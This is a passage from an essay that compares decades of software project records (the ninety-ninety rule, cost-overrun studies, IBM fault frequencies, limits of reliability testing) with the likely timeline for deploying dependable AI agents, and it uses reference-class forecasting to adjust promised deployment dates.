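The lack of growth is harder to dismiss. Naam compares July with an average that includes July, which hides part of any improvement. But if the horizon had doubled every four months, it would still have been about 70% longer in July than in the middle of the period, and the comparison should have shown that. Researchers may have given agents more demanding work as the models improved, so that a 15-minute task in July required more judgment than one in January. OpenAI also reported that success rates rose at several levels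 of difficulty over those months, which suggests that progress did not stop completely.

These findings could be consistent if agents improved at each kind of work while researchers kept giving them harder kinds. An estimate of 13 months per nine could then hold for any fixed task, even though researchers would still have to step in about as often as before.

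## What the record of software projects suggests

Tests of AI agents cover only a few years, but programmers have been recording late projects and rare faults for decades. Those records can show whether software also has a long tail, even though it has no cables or grippers to wear out.

### The ninety-ninety rule

In early 1985, Jon Bentley of Bell Labs asked readers of his column in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, for advice that would fit on a bumper sticker. He printed the replies that September in *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science* (Bentley, 1985). Tom Cargill, also of Bell Labs, replied that the first 90% of the code takes the first 90% of the development time, and that the remaining 10% takes "the other 90 percent of the development time."

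The joke is that the two shares of development time add up to 180%. On a ten-month plan, a program that looked nine-tenths finished after nine months would need nine more months. Cargill offered no data, and Bentley told readers to take all the sayings with a grain of salt. Bentley called this one the Rule of Credibility, but programmers now know it as the ninety-ninety rule. *Ninety-Ninety Rule*, an entry in an online dictionary of programmers' slang, compares it to a law attributed to Douglas Hartree, an early British computer scientist. Under that law, the time left to complete a project tends to become constant.

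Cargill's rule implies that progress so far can be a poor guide to the time remaining, which is also the roboticists' complaint about demonstrations. The rule concerns how much code programmers have written and how long it took them, so it doesn't predict how often the finished program will fail.

### How far projects overrun

The best-known figures on software overruns come from CHAOS, a 1994 report by the Standish Group, a consultancy that surveyed 365 IT executives about 8,380 applications. According to the summary in *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023), about 16% of projects met their budget, deadline and specification, 53% finished late, over budget and with features missing, and companies cancelled the other 31%. Many later writers repeated the report's average cost overrun of 189%.

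Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2006) challenged that figure in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*. They compared it with other surveys, which had found much smaller overruns, and objected to how Standish chose and questioned its respondents. According to *A Brief History of the Waterfall Model* (2025), they complained that Standish had asked executives to share stories of failure, so bad projects were likely to be overrepresented.

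It isn't clear what Standish's 189% measures. Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, give Standish's average overrun as 89%, which would make 189% the total cost as a share of the estimate. Even 89% is more than twice the 30–40% they found in other surveys. InfoQ reports that Standish's figure fell from 189% to 142% in two years, which raised doubts about whether Standish had changed its method.

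*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) compared budgets with actual costs for 1,471 projects, most of them at public agencies and in the United States. The average cost overrun was only 27%, but one project in six went over budget by an average of 200% and over schedule by almost 70%. If every project counts equally, that sixth alone adds 33 percentage points to the average, so the other projects must have come in about 8% under budget on average.

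Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, found a similar pattern in 4,677 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. The average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, which happens to match Cargill's 180%. But the median was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget. In the worst overrun, planners estimated $1,500 for a job that cost $425,000, more than 280 times as much.

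About 11% of the projects cost more than double their estimates. Above that level the overruns fit a power law, in which the share of these projects costing more than *x* times the estimate is

(*x*/2)^(−1.3).

By this formula, about one in eight of the projects that more than doubled in cost would cost over ten times the estimate. The actual fraction was higher. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also left out cancelled projects, and the companies that agreed to share records may have managed their projects better than most.

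They attribute the extreme overruns to problems that spread from one part of a system to the parts that depend on it. They simulated projects with 300 components, a few of which had many others depending on them, and let one randomly chosen component run over its cost. The simulated totals also followed a power law, but only for projects that cost more than about 29 times the estimate, whereas the pattern in real projects began at twice the estimate. The simulation shows that dependencies can produce extreme overruns, but it is weak evidence that they caused the real ones.

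### Adjusting a promised date

People who plan their own projects tend to imagine each step going as intended and pay too little attention to how similar projects turned out. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Experience may not correct it when a few projects cause most of the damage. If one project in six goes badly wrong, a manager who has run five has a 40% chance of never having seen it happen. *Double Whammy* (2013) argues that this pattern leads people to underestimate risk even without optimism.

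In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster picks a set of similar finished projects, called the reference class, works out how far each one missed its original estimate, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. Flyvbjerg and Budzier say the method, based on work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, has become mandatory for big public projects in Britain and Denmark.

Suppose a company promises that an agent will be handling its refunds in 12 months. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had schedule data for 962 projects, and the delays of those that ran more than 8% late followed a power law. If *s* is the share of projects that run at least that late, the share taking more than *x* times the promised duration is

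*s* · (*x*/1.08)^(−2.3).

To accept a risk *r* of missing the new date, the company should multiply its promised duration by

*x* = 1.08 · (*s*/*r*)^(1/2.3).

The study does not give *s*, so the table uses two values. The higher one fits Moløkken and Jørgensen's finding that 60–80% of projects took more time or effort than planned.

| Chance of finishing by the date | If half of projects run more than 8% late | If 70% do |
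|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 months | 15 months |
| 80% | 19 months | 22 months |
| 90% | 26 months | 30 months |
| 95% | 35 months | 41 months |

The company could keep its promise almost unchanged if it accepted an even chance of being late. If it planned to dismiss its refund staff on the day the agent started, it would be wiser to allow two years or more. But even the 95% dates are only about three years away, so the record of overruns gives little reason to expect a one-year software project to take a decade. This comparison makes software look somewhat better than it should, because it ignores cancelled projects and a finished system may still be unreliable.

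### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

Bentley's column also describes a bug that Vic Vyssotsky introduced in the early 1960s when he rewrote part of a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) to make it faster. Nobody noticed the bug for two years because none of the more than 100,000 compilations in that time had used that part.

In a 1984 study, Edward Adams of IBM measured how common such faults are. He sorted the faults in nine large IBM products by the average time each would take to cause a problem for one user. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reprints the results. The table below groups the figures for one product and adds the share of failures each group would cause, calculated from how often its faults appear.

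| Average time for one fault to cause a problem | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 to 16 years | 4% | 78% |
| 50 to 160 years | 15% | 16% |
| 500 to 1,600 years | 47% | 5% |
| 5,000 years | 34% | 0.7% |

Fixing the most common 4% of faults would prevent more than three-quarters of the failures. Cutting the failure rate tenfold would take about 12% of all the fixes, and the next tenfold cut would take another 48%. A third tenfold cut would take another 35% or so, which means the number of fixes needed for each cut eventually stops growing, as it did in the bug frequencies that Brady and colleagues described. The other eight products have similar figures.

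IBM could find the rarest faults because it had many customers, just as a large fleet of robots exposes rare failures sooner. Adams found that most of the benefit came from removing a few frequent faults early. Because fixes sometimes introduce new errors, he thought the typical user would do better to wait for a problem before installing the fix for most faults that surfaced after hundreds of months of use.

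Newer software also has faults that last for years. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) found that faults in that version of the Linux operating system remained for 2.5 to 3 years on average, although the kinds most likely to have visible effects lasted as little as one year. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) cites research in which programmers fixed most faults within a week of introducing them, while a significant number remained for more than a year. Ordinary software therefore has a long tail of faults even without a physical machine, but the tail does not always matter, because a user who meets a harmless fault once in 5,000 years has no reason to pay to have it removed.

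### The limits of testing

When a failure could kill people, even very rare faults matter, and testing may not be able to rule them out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long such testing would take. Suppose an aircraft's control software must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy that just met this requirement would run for an average of more than a million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

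Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether engineers could test less by measuring how quickly a program improves with each fix, then extrapolating. In one program, each fix cut the failure rate by about three-quarters on average, so a tenfold reduction took fewer than two fixes. At that pace, 23 fixes would meet the aircraft standard, but the 23rd bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

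Separately written versions of a program tend to fail together, so letting them vote does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate programmers wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood says this happens because programmers make similar mistakes and because some inputs are harder for everybody. Copies of one language model have even more in common than separate teams of programmers do.

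Most agents don't need to meet an aircraft standard. Littlewood calculates that about 46,000 trials without a failure would give 99% confidence in a 99.99% success rate. Many copies of an agent could run those trials within hours, but someone also has to check that each result is right. Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than running the program. If each check took a person 20 minutes, 46,000 checks would take nearly eight years of full-time work. Testing agents therefore takes much less labor where a computer can check the answers.

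The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England shows how engineers can rely on a system without proving everything by testing. Its main protection software has about 100,000 lines of code. Experts concluded that the evidence supported a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands, not the one in 10,000 originally required. A much simpler hard-wired system backs up the software.

Littlewood shows why a simple backup helps. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and engineers are 99% sure that the backup has no flaws. If a flaw in the backup is no more likely when the main system fails, the chance that both fail is at most one in a million. An airline could apply this by capping refunds in a few lines of ordinary code that its agent cannot change. The cap would prevent enormous refunds, but not a small refund to the wrong person.

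Littlewood also distinguishes the reliability a system has from the reliability anyone can demonstrate before using it. Some recent aircraft had proved as safe in service as their makers claimed, even though tests could not have shown this in advance. Similarly, an agent could be more reliable than its developers can show, so a shortage of test evidence is no reason to assume it will fail often.

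### Whether AI fits the record

Deploying an AI agent resembles an ordinary IT project in that staff have to connect it to old databases, decide what it may do and handle cases nobody planned for. Levi Strauss had similar trouble when it replaced its computer systems on a proposed budget of less than $5 million. Walmart, a major customer, required the new system to work with its own, and Levi Strauss later had to close its three US distribution centers for a week because it could not fill orders. Flyvbjerg and Budzier report that the company took a charge of $192.5 million.

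Buying a finished product may not avoid these problems. *Overspend?* (2013) found that projects to install standard software looked easy but had the highest risk of an extreme overrun, at 26%. It also found that projects were three times as likely to have an extreme overrun when the people involved described them as unique. A company that dismisses this record because it considers AI unlike earlier software may therefore be more likely to have such an overrun, although some projects really are unusual.

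Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant change in the size of software project overruns over the 13 years their data cover, even though tools improved. Managers may have used the better tools to attempt harder projects, much as OpenAI's researchers may have given their agents more demanding work as the models improved.

The main weakness of the comparison is that an overrun measures an error in planning. Eveleens and Verhoef made this point about CHAOS, which defined success by how closely a project met its original estimates. If a manager doubles every estimate, most overruns disappear, but the software is no more reliable. A project can also finish on budget and deliver a system that fails one time in ten. Overruns are therefore weak evidence of how long an agent would take to go from a 99% success rate to 99.9%. Adams's data are more relevant, but they concern programs that people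 wrote line by line.

Ordinary programs are also easier to repair than AI agents. As Littlewood explains, a program that fails on an input will normally fail again under exactly the same conditions until someone fixes the fault. An agent may fail at a task it completed a minute earlier, so its faults can be harder to trace.

### Forecasting capability and dependable use

Forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. If people already expect AI to reach a benchmark score later than it does, multiplying their estimated time by a typical software overrun makes the estimate less accurate.

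The two records are compatible because they cover different kinds of forecast. Benchmark forecasters predict when the first model from any developer will reach a given score, while deployment forecasters predict when one company will get a system working with its own data, staff and customers. Deployment forecasters often want approval for the project, which gives them a reason to promise an early date.

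Each part of a plan therefore needs its own reference class. Suppose an insurer expects a good enough model in a year and plans to spend another year connecting it to its claims system. Applying the table's 80% adjustment, with half of projects running late, to the whole plan would extend it from 24 months to 39. Applying it only to the integration work would give 31 months, or 25 if the model arrives six months early. The estimate of 13 to 19 months for each further nine applies to the wait for the model, because it extrapolates from tests.

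The insurer would still need time to learn whether it could trust the system. Littlewood cites a rule that if software has run for a certain time without failing, it has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. After six months without a serious error, the insurer's system would have only an even chance of going another six months without one.
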